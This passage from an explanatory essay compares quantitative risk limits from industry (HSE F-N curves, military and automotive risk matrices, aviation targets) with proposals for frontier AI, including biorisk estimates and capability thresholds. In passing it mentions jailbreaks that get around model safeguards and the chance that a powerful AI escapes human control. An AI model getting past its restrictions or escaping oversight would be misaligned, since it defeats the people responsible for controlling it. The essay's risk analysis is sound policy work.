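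HSE based the figure on a judgment about Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to several large industrial installations. After Parliament discussed reports on the danger and the companies made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE cautions that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

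ONR is stricter about nuclear sites. Its upper level for accidents that kill 100 or more people, including those who die of cancer years later, is 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole site. Extending HSE's criterion to 100 deaths at a slope of −1 would give 1 in 10,000 a year, which is ten times as lenient.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also starts just above 50 people. The match is probably a coincidence, and SB 53 includes serious injuries while HSE counts only deaths. The table starts from HSE's figure and extends its line, at both slopes, to the sizes of disaster that worry AI legislators. It is only an illustration, since no AI law adopts these numbers and HSE never meant them for software.

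| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit at slope −1 | Yearly limit at slope −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 20,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 800 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 128 quintillion |

The hypothetical model introduced at the start has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that kills 20,000 people. Its risk to any one person is thousands of times below the "broadly acceptable" line, but its chance of enabling such an attack is 200 times the less strict limit in this table. Two readers disagreed about whether the developer had to wait three months for a filter that would halve that chance. Under this limit both would be wrong, because the developer couldn't release the model even with the filter, which would only bring the chance down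 to 100 times the limit.

The bottom row shows how extreme the extrapolated limits can get. A yearly chance of 1 in 800 billion adds up to less than 2% over a period as long as the present age of the universe. It is hard to say what a developer could do differently to meet such a limit, or how anyone would notice if the developer failed to meet it.

Regulators also still consider cost, but they do so earlier, when they choose the limit. HSE is stricter about new housing beside a chemical plant than about homes already there, partly because refusing planning permission is cheap compared with altering what exists. By the same reasoning, an unreleased AI model should face a stricter limit than one that millions of people already rely on.

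### Per model, per developer or for the whole industry

HSE applies its criterion to "a single major industrial activity", which means everything one company controls at one location, an entire pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A chemical company therefore can't meet the criterion by treating each storage tank on a site as a separate activity.

AI has no site boundary to define what a risk limit covers. Suppose a legislature adopted the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 1,000 people, when ten developers each had 20 equally risky models on the market. The total risk allowed would depend on whether the limit applied to each model, each developer or all the developers together.

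| The limit covers | Allowed per model | Allowed per developer | Allowed for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| each model | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| each developer | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| the industry | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The same number in a statute could thus permit a disaster every 500 years or every 100,000 years. If the legislature also split an industry limit equally among biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, each model's share for each danger would fall to 1 in 60 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration once split its limits for rocket launches in this way. It had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for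 all three. The total hardly changed, but a launch with a lot of debris and no toxic gas became easier to license.

A limit on each unit's risk also lets the total risk rise as an industry grows. American reactor designs must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years for each reactor. Across 400 reactors, roughly the number operating worldwide, that would allow one damaged core every 25 years on average.

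Adding up the risks of AI models, as the table does, may be a mistake. A terrorist group would presumably use whichever model served it best, so a second model of equal ability adds little danger. That is a reason to limit marginal risk, the amount each model adds. But Koessler and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower version of this problem, in which developers compare each model with the latest ones and nobody notices the total risk rising. If the limit lets each release add a 1-in-a-million risk to the existing risk, a hundred releases can add 1 in 10,000 without breaking it.

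The period a limit covers also matters. The FAA's limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from landing safely is 1 in a billion per flight-hour, while nuclear regulators set yearly limits. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but a group could take several years to build a biological weapon, and its attack would then fall outside that period. A short, dangerous period can also add little to a yearly figure. If a developer tested agents without safeguards for two weeks, at a risk equivalent to 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of a disaster during the test would be only 1 in 26,000. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept averaging over a longer period as the sole justification for a temporary rise in risk.

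### Numbers proposed for AI

Most work on AI since 2024 argues that somebody should set a limit but doesn't propose a number. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with limits stated as likelihood and severity, and regulators, who have more legitimacy, to set them eventually. Their main argument is that such limits deal directly with harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may target an ability that turns out to be harmless. They add that a company that sets its limit in advance can't easily decide, after seeing the risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides a severity scale with bands of deaths from 0–10 up to 10 million. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the board of a hypothetical single project to build human-level AI set the limits.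 The board might tolerate less risk of losing control irreversibly than of power becoming concentrated in a few hands.

Companies have been slow to adopt numerical risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework only implies one through the model abilities it lists as dangerous. The evaluators advise stating the maximum acceptable risk in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for such limits.

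*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, on how small the risk of human extinction should be. If people accept a 1-in-10-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, Russell says, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

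The multiples imply that the present risk is about 1 in 1,000. Whitworth attributes much higher estimates to the heads of AI companies, 10% to 25% for catastrophic harm or worse, though those aren't yearly figures. The starting point is 1,000 times stricter than the American requirement for reactor designs.

Russell's limit is lenient by the standards of an F-N curve, because it requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times as rare as a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8 million times as many, and a line with a slope of −1 would require it to be 8 million times as rare. Russell probably wanted a figure that nobody could call excessive, and didn't mean to suggest that large disasters matter less per death. According to NDTV, Russell asked governments in February 2026 to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which an F-N line does for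 deaths.

The physicist Arthur Compton approved the first atomic bomb test in 1945 after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than 1 in 3 million. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. This would be an estimate, so using it as a test requires setting a maximum acceptable value. Compton's own odds would be a poor limit because, with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a 1-in-3-million chance of killing everyone comes to nearly 800 expected deaths from a single test.

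### Precision, anchors and consent

One objection to such limits is that even nuclear engineers lack estimates precise enough to apply them. For a plutonium fire at a fuel reprocessing plant, ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), a guide for inspectors, lists typical uncertainties of a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the estimate of how much plutonium escapes and a factor of 20 in the estimate of how it spreads through the air. ONR concludes that safety cases "should not place too much emphasis on absolute estimates of risk" without empirical support. AI developers have less evidence than nuclear engineers because there are few past incidents to learn from and because governments have the information about attackers, even though developers know their own models.

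ONR nevertheless keeps its limits, which have no legal force but help inspectors decide where to look more closely. For the worst accidents, ONR also wants a company to show that a large release of radioactivity is physically impossible, or that its safety measures make one extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". Koessler and colleagues similarly want numerical limits to inform decisions about AI, but not to determine them until risk estimates improve.

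A rough estimate is sometimes good enough. If honest estimates for the invented model ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, all of them would exceed the illustrative limit of 1 in 2 million for 20,000 deaths. Uncertainty about the probability would matter only if the range straddled the limit. The developer has a harder task, because it would have to show that the probability is below 1 in 2 million, and it has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different outside assessor, so that nobody can steer the overall estimate.

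The choice of starting point is harder to defend. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable levels range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The highest is a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and the lowest is a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country. Regulators also don't always base their decisions on the numbers. Britain began to license adventure centers after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, although HSE notes that the historical risk of death was low.

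Some anchors have a better basis. ONR explains that HSE set its tolerability levels for nuclear power by comparing them with other risks that society bears in return for benefits. The NRC made a similar comparison with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. To do the same, an AI regulator would need an industry with comparable benefits, which may not exist. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, so refusing to choose a number only hides the choice. That is a good argument for having a limit, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion.

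Accepting the risks of coal or flying does not mean accepting the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes Russell's complaint that governments let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". This objection is strongest against a limit that a company sets for itself. A public limit has at least some political consent behind it. Parliament discussed Canvey Island, the NRC consulted the public on its goals, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation.

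HSE also makes its individual limit ten times as strict for the public, who have the risk imposed on them, as for workers. The residents of Canvey Island could at least vote against the ministers who called their risk tolerable. Most of the people an engineered pandemic might kill cannot vote in California or anywhere else in the United States, so a limit set there would not have their consent, however strict it was.

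## Risk matrices and the engineering definition of unreasonable risk

Engineers often have to judge a danger before they know its probability well enough to plot it on an F-N curve. Many of them use a *risk matrix*, a table that assigns a risk rating to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. For example, an engineer who judges a fire's likelihood to be "remote" and its severity "critical" reads the rating from the cell where those categories meet. Each rating comes with a required action, such as fixing the problem or getting a senior official's permission to accept the risk.

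### Who signs for a serious risk

One of the best-known risk matrices is in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), which covers weapons, vehicles and software.

| Likelihood over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
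| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A mishap is *catastrophic* if it could kill or totally disable someone, significantly and irreversibly damage the environment, or cost $10 million or more. It is *critical* if it could put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million, and *marginal* if it could cause someone to miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000. Anything less severe is *negligible*. The probabilities in the first column are examples from an appendix. A program without data can use verbal descriptions instead, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for a remote mishap.

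Before anyone exposes people to a known hazard, an official must formally accept the risk. The standard leaves the choice of official to the Pentagon's acquisition rules, which let a program manager accept a Low or Medium risk but require the program executive officer to accept a Serious risk and the service's top acquisition official to accept a High risk. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users, equal in rank to the accepting official, must also agree beforehand.

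The matrix does not forbid a High risk. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation, so acceptability depends on that official's judgment rather than on a numerical limit.

It gives firmer guidance on safeguards, which it ranks in order of preference. A program should first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then make it less likely or less severe, then add protective devices, then warnings, and only then rely on signs, procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it should avoid relying on that last group alone. In an AI company, keeping pathogen research out of the training data would rank near the top, and a usage policy that forbids making weapons would rank at the bottom.

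The matrix would rate the invented model, with its 1-in-10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 20,000 people, as Serious, because the risk is catastrophic but remote. Waiting three months for the better filter would cut the chance to 1 in 20,000, which is still remote, so the rating would stay the same even though the expected deaths would halve. The matrix also doesn't settle the disagreement between the two readers about that delay, because it leaves the decision to one official, who might agree with either of them.

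### Scoring a brake failure

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines "unreasonable risk" as risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Like the reasonable person in SB 1047, this definition is hard to apply on its own. The standard makes it usable by giving each hazard an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the standard's vocabulary volume, the level specifies which requirements a manufacturer must meet to "avoid unreasonable residual risk".

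Engineers work out the level from three scores. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. ISO prints a table of levels for 36 combinations of scores, but adding the three numbers gives the same results.

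| Sum of the scores | Level |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | ordinary quality management |

Suppose a fault disables a car's brakes while the driver is braking hard in heavy traffic at 40 to 100 kilometers an hour. People could die (S3), drivers are often in this situation (E4), and few of them could avoid the crash (C3). The scores add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. Suppose a different fault makes the car swerve during an emergency maneuver at over 100 kilometers an hour. This is just as deadly and hard to control, but such maneuvers are uncommon (E2), so the total is 8 and the hazard is ASIL B. If a hazard scores differently in different situations, engineers use the highest level.

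Level D has the strictest rules on design and testing, and a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

The engineers assume that the brakes fail, judge how bad that would be, and use the answer to decide how unlikely they have to make the failure. None of the scores is the probability that the brakes will fail, which is sensible because that probability is hard to estimate for something nobody has built yet. But this method also means that a manufacturer shows that a risk is reasonable by following the standard, without having to apply "societal moral concepts". Those were considered, if at all, when the committee drew up the table. An ISO standard needs approval from 75% of the national bodies that vote on it, which is an indirect way to measure a society's morals, though perhaps no more so than asking a jury.

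The scores also depend on who gives them. Two analysts rating a generic braking system considered a fault that makes the car speed up on a busy, fast road. They agreed about severity and exposure, but one thought drivers could normally control the car and the other thought they couldn't, a one-point difference that changes the result by a whole safety level.

### One in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation regulators instead set a numerical limit of about 1 in a billion per flight hour for *catastrophic* failures, which would probably destroy the aircraft and kill many people.

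Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates and an assumed number of failure types. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or 1 per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that rate, which comes to 1 in a billion per flight hour. The choice of 100 was arbitrary, and choosing 1,000 would have made the limit ten times as strict.

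The aviation limit is only ten times as strict as the hardware target for ASIL D, but the expected number of failures per year differs much more. If airliners fly 100 million hours a year, a failure that just meets the limit would happen about once in ten years. If a country's drivers spend 100 billion hours a year on the road, roughly the American figure, a fault that just meets the ASIL D target could happen 1,000 times a year. The difference may be reasonable, because not every such fault would cause a crash and a car crash kills fewer people than an air crash.

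Aviation rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A model whose only protection against misuse is one filter would not meet this requirement.

Regulators don't apply the 1-in-a-billion figure to software, though, because nobody knows how to estimate the chance that a programming error will crash a plane. Instead, they require more rigorous development and testing where an error would do more harm, much as ISO 26262 does. AI developers who admire the figure should remember that aviation doesn't use it even for conventional code.

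### When "high" is smaller than "medium"

Risk matrices often fail even to put risks in the right order, as the risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008. He scored probability and severity from 0 to 1 and split each scale at 0.5. A hazard rates high if both scores are above 0.5, medium if one is, and low if neither is. A hazard with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.51 therefore rates high, with an expected harm of 0.26. Another with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 1.0 rates only medium, although its expected harm is 0.49. A manager who started with the highest-rated hazards would deal with the smaller risk first.

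This would happen even if Cox had put the split elsewhere. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points with equal expected harm lie on a curve, while the borders between cells are vertical or horizontal lines. The borders can't follow the curve, so where two ratings meet, some risks on the lower-rated side will be larger than some on the higher-rated side.

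The errors are worst when common hazards are mild and rare ones are severe, as they often are. Suppose that each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 rates medium, with an expected harm of 0.035, while one with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 rates low, even though its expected harm is 0.14. Every hazard that rates low on this matrix has a higher expected harm than every hazard that rates medium, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

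Cox then worked out what a matrix can still guarantee. At a minimum, everything in its top category should be a larger risk than everything in its bottom category. On scales from 0 to 1, this requires that no top-rated cell share an edge with a bottom-rated one or sit in the bottom row or left column. Cox added two further conditions: a matrix shouldn't jump straight from the bottom rating to the top, and it should treat equal risks alike at the extremes. Only one pattern for a three-by-three matrix meets all these conditions. The bottom row and left column are low, the top right corner is high, and everything else is medium. This pattern works poorly for catastrophes, because if the likelihood scale has three equal parts, a disaster with a 30% chance of happening rates low.

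MIL-STD-882E avoids the most serious form of this problem because its categories mostly increase by factors of ten. With the appendix's probabilities, the smallest expected financial loss that it rates High is $10,000, and the largest that it rates Low is under $1,000. But neighboring ratings still overlap. A 1-in-500 chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $20,000, rates High, while a 90% chance of losing $900,000, an expected loss of $810,000, rates only Serious.

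Some organizations make the problem worse by doing arithmetic with the categories. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that numbers likelihoods from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 to 4. The score in each cell is a weighted sum of the two. A catastrophe that will almost never happen scores 2.8, the same as a highly likely marginal loss. The scores run from 1.0 to 4.4, which, if read as quantities, implies that the worst risk is only about four times as large as the most trivial.

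Published matrices have similar faults. The Society of Petroleum Engineers summarizes a review of 30 oil and gas papers that recommend risk matrices and demonstrate one. Most of the papers colored their cells inconsistently, and some red cells represented smaller risks than yellow ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and concludes that engineers should give up matrices and use numbers throughout.

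A program can also lower its risk ratings without making anything safer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns of "accident splitting", in which an analyst divides one accident into several, each with a lower risk. In the American matrix, a fatal fire with a 1-in-200 chance rates High. If an analyst listed ten causes of fire separately, each with a 1-in-2,000 chance, each would rate Serious, and none would need the top official's approval. An AI developer could do the same by rating each pathogen separately.

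### What matrices are good for

Defenders of matrices tend to accept the mathematical criticisms. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, repeats Cox's list of limitations and agrees that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but values them for starting a discussion and focusing decision-makers' attention. In a comment on the Eight to Late article, Glen Alleman describes how a crewed spaceflight program used a matrix. For each class of risk, such as propulsion, the engineers defined all five levels of each scale in specific engineering terms. A risk board then placed each risk in the matrix and scheduled the work needed to reduce it.

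This defense is fair for the spaceflight program's matrix, because most of the value came from the definitions and the board. It is also fair for MIL-STD-882E as a way of deciding who approves a risk. If a rating is one step too low, the wrong official approves the risk, but a named person has still looked at it and taken responsibility. The same error is more serious if the rating alone decides whether a product may be sold.

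Evidence suggests that people don't use risk matrices consistently. When assessors rated the hazards of public leisure activities, including travel, they gave vastly different ratings to the same hazard. Long reflection didn't bring their ratings much closer, partly because they held different beliefs and views of the world.

Experiments on how well people read a finished matrix have had slightly better results. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments with 2,699 people in total. In the first, 1,426 British adults saw two imaginary flood risks, either in one of three kinds of matrix or in a short paragraph of text, and answered questions such as which risk had fallen more. People didn't always do better with a matrix than with the text. It helped to label categories that rise by factors of five as 1, 5, 25,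 125 and 625 rather than 1 to 5, presumably because people take the plain numbers to mean equal steps. But these experiments only tested how well people read a matrix, which is easier than filling one in.

Wall's more basic objection is that a risk also depends on how the decision-maker feels about the possible outcomes, which a matrix hides in its colors. Wall simulates the cost of earthquakes to an imaginary owner of infrastructure over 20 years. If the owner regards any total above 20 as a loss, the risk is significant. If the owner doesn't mind costs until they pass about 28, the same earthquakes pose no significant risk. The two readers of SB 1047 were in much the same position. A matrix would have given them both the same answer only because whoever colored its cells had already chosen between their views.

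### Driverless cars and the construction site

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has tried to show that an AI system meets the car industry's standard, the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo (2025) published the twelve criteria it uses to decide whether its software is ready for the road, and acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to decide this. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the criteria cover stated requirements, performance in the places where the cars will drive, known risks, and monitoring to catch new ones. Waymo uses several criteria because "no single metric or methodology" can evaluate safety on its own.

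Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is a lot of evidence about injuries but much less about deaths, because American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three over that distance.

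On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

The 82% figure can be correct and the suspension still justified. If one mile in a million involves a freeway closure like this one, 270 million miles include only 270 such miles. The cars could do badly on all of them and the average would hardly change. The comparison counts crashes with injuries, so these incidents wouldn't have affected it at all. Waymo's view that no single metric is enough looks correct, although the other eleven criteria evidently didn't prevent the cars from entering the closure either.

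ISO 26262 is an incomplete guide to unreasonable risk because it deals only with malfunctions. A driverless car can enter a closed road with every part in working order if its software classifies the scene incorrectly. Similarly, a frontier model can explain how to grow a pathogen without any part of it having failed.

### Fifty deaths and fifty million in one row

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, nevertheless allows a developer to express its estimate of a large-scale risk as a risk matrix, in words or in numbers. One of its examples combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. The severity scale in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* could serve as one axis of such a matrix.

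A risk matrix can misrank the most severe risks because its top severity row has no upper limit. Suppose a developer's matrix has a top row for more than 50 deaths, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and likelihood columns that each cover a factor of ten. One model has a 1-in-500 chance of helping someone kill 60 people, so its expected harm is 0.12 deaths. A second has a 1-in-5,000 chance of helping someone kill 6 million, so its expected harm is 1,200 deaths. Both go in the top row, and the first goes in the higher likelihood column. The matrix will therefore rate the second model as no worse than the first, and quite possibly as safer, although its expected harm is 10,000 times as large.

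Older risk matrices also have a top category with no upper limit, but this matters less for the accidents they cover. The top category in MIL-STD-882E starts at one death, and few of the accidents engineers rate with it could kill more than a few hundred people. For AI, the top category covers everything from a bad bus crash to human extinction, and those death tolls differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

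The developer could add rows. If each row covered ten times as many deaths as the one below, it would need nine rows to get from 50 deaths to the whole human population. It would also need many more columns, because the lowest likelihood category is usually open-ended too. Sutherland and colleagues took their likelihood categories from Britain's National Risk Register, where the lowest is anything under 1 in 500, so a 1-in-1,000 chance and a 1-in-a-billion chance fall in the same category. A matrix with enough rows and columns to make these distinctions is roughly an F-N curve drawn in steps, and the developer would need the same probability estimates it had hoped to avoid.

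The ISO method wouldn't work any better. An engineered pandemic would score S3 for severity and C3 for controllability, but only E1 for exposure if situations in which someone is ready to release a pathogen are very rare. These scores add up to 7, so the pandemic would be rated ASIL A, three levels below a brake failure.

The military standard's signature requirement looks more useful. An AI company could require its chief executive to sign for any High risk. A counterpart to the standard's user representative would be harder to find, because nobody at the company represents the people a pandemic would kill.

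A second matrix, for software, replaces likelihood with the amount of control the software has, so a program that acts on its own needs more rigorous checks than one that only advises a person. This would be a reasonable way to sort AI agents, because a developer can observe before release whether an agent will be able to run commands or spend money without approval, but can only guess at the probability of a catastrophe. It wouldn't work for biological weapons, where the danger is the advice itself, because a model that only gives advice would get one of the lower ratings.

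## From risk limits to capability thresholds

A developer that fills in a risk matrix still has to guess how likely a catastrophe is. Most AI companies avoid this by using capability thresholds, such as whether a model can coach a novice through making a virus. The usefulness of a threshold depends on how closely the capability is linked to risk, but developers have mostly chosen capabilities without working out that link.

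### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues compare three things a rule could measure. The computation used in training is the easiest to measure, because a developer knows it before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to danger. They would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capabilities are a better guide, and a developer can test for them. Risk is what the public cares about, but estimates of it are unreliable.

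One proposal is for a company to first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which abilities would push the risk past that level, and then test its models for those abilities. One advantage is consistency. If a company estimates every danger in expected deaths, it can notice if its capability threshold for cyberattacks tolerates ten times as much harm as its threshold for biological weapons, which it couldn't do if it set each threshold separately.

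The other advantage is that companies consider how likely a catastrophe is. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to one. They think this can make thresholds too strict, since an attacker may face other obstacles, or too lax, if the chosen ability is so advanced that a weaker model is already dangerous.

At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they remained free to define those thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or something else. Most have chosen capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues describe the opposite order in established risk management, where an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyzes any particular danger.

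### Working backwards from an epidemic

To derive a capability threshold, a developer has to choose a harm scenario, break it into steps, and estimate how a capability changes each step. The developer then sets a tolerable level of risk and works out what level of capability and which safeguards would keep the risk below that level.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Anthrax attacks and state weapons programs would need separate analyses. A threshold covers only the scenarios used to set it, yet Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

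In simplified form, Righetti's model is

yearly chance of an epidemic = people able to do it × share who try each year × chance that an attack spreads

The second column of figures assumes a model that coaches people in the laboratory, helps them plan the attack, and raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%.

| Step | Baseline | With AI coaching |
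| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly attempts per million biology PhDs | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Yearly attempts per million other science graduates | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |

The number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks non-biologists are much less likely to try. So the risk from a given ability depends heavily on a guess about motives, and testing the model cannot improve that guess.

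Righetti puts the deaths from such an epidemic at around 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. After simulating all the uncertainties together, he estimates that coaching would raise expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model put expected deaths with coaching at 8,000 a year.

These headline figures are the middle of very wide ranges, so they understate the expected harm. Righetti's range for the coaching scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, with a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. That 5% chance alone adds more than 15,000 deaths a year to the average, so the average must exceed 14,000.

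Righetti does not decide how much risk is tolerable, so his analysis stops before the last two steps.

### What 68 forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) contains a larger set of estimates, from a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

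Each participant estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) had reached each of thirteen capabilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Another was enabling half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus.

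The table gives the median expert's answers. The last column multiplies each probability by 100,000 deaths, so it is a minimum.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| Models match the top virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

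If an epidemic killed 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's central estimate, every figure in the last column would be 25 times as large.

The experts in this study considered safeguards only for the scenarios in which AI lets non-experts make influenza, and for those scenarios their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. People often quote the study as showing a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% and a fall back to 0.4%, which starts the fall from the wrong figure. The 0.4% also assumes two safeguards together. Developers would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A developer can't count on this screening when it decides whether to release a model.

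Oddly, the medians imply that a high score on a virology test is more dangerous than half of the untrained population being able to make influenza. Perhaps the experts thought that a model with a high score would also help skilled attackers, or took an early high score as a sign that AI was advancing faster than they had assumed. But the estimates are too rough for the difference between 1.25% and 1.5% to mean much.

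The next step is to set a tolerable risk. The limit has to apply to the *increase* in risk, because even a harmless model would fail an absolute limit. Extending HSE's criterion for major accidents to 100,000 deaths, using the less strict slope, gives an absolute limit of 1 in 10 million a year. The experts' baseline is 30,000 times that limit before any of these capabilities arrives.

Suppose a regulator tolerates an increase of 0.2 percentage points, or at least 200 expected deaths a year. A model that lets half of non-experts make influenza adds 0.95 points without safeguards and 0.1 points with them. The developer may therefore release it only if both safeguards are in place. If the regulator tolerated only 0.05 points, the safeguards would not be enough.

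### Solving for the line

Those estimates show that the safeguards are necessary once half of non-experts can make the virus, but not at what point below half they become necessary. A follow-up survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026), helps fill that gap. It asked 77 forecasters about a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet and LLMs from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

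The models did not help. With the internet alone, 6.6% of novices completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had LLMs, a difference of about one person. The median forecaster had expected 12% with the internet alone and 27% with LLMs. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak (including one caused by a laboratory accident) in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

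The forecasters also estimated the risk if a later trial, with newer models, found higher success rates.

| Novices with LLMs who complete the tasks | Median yearly chance of an outbreak |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

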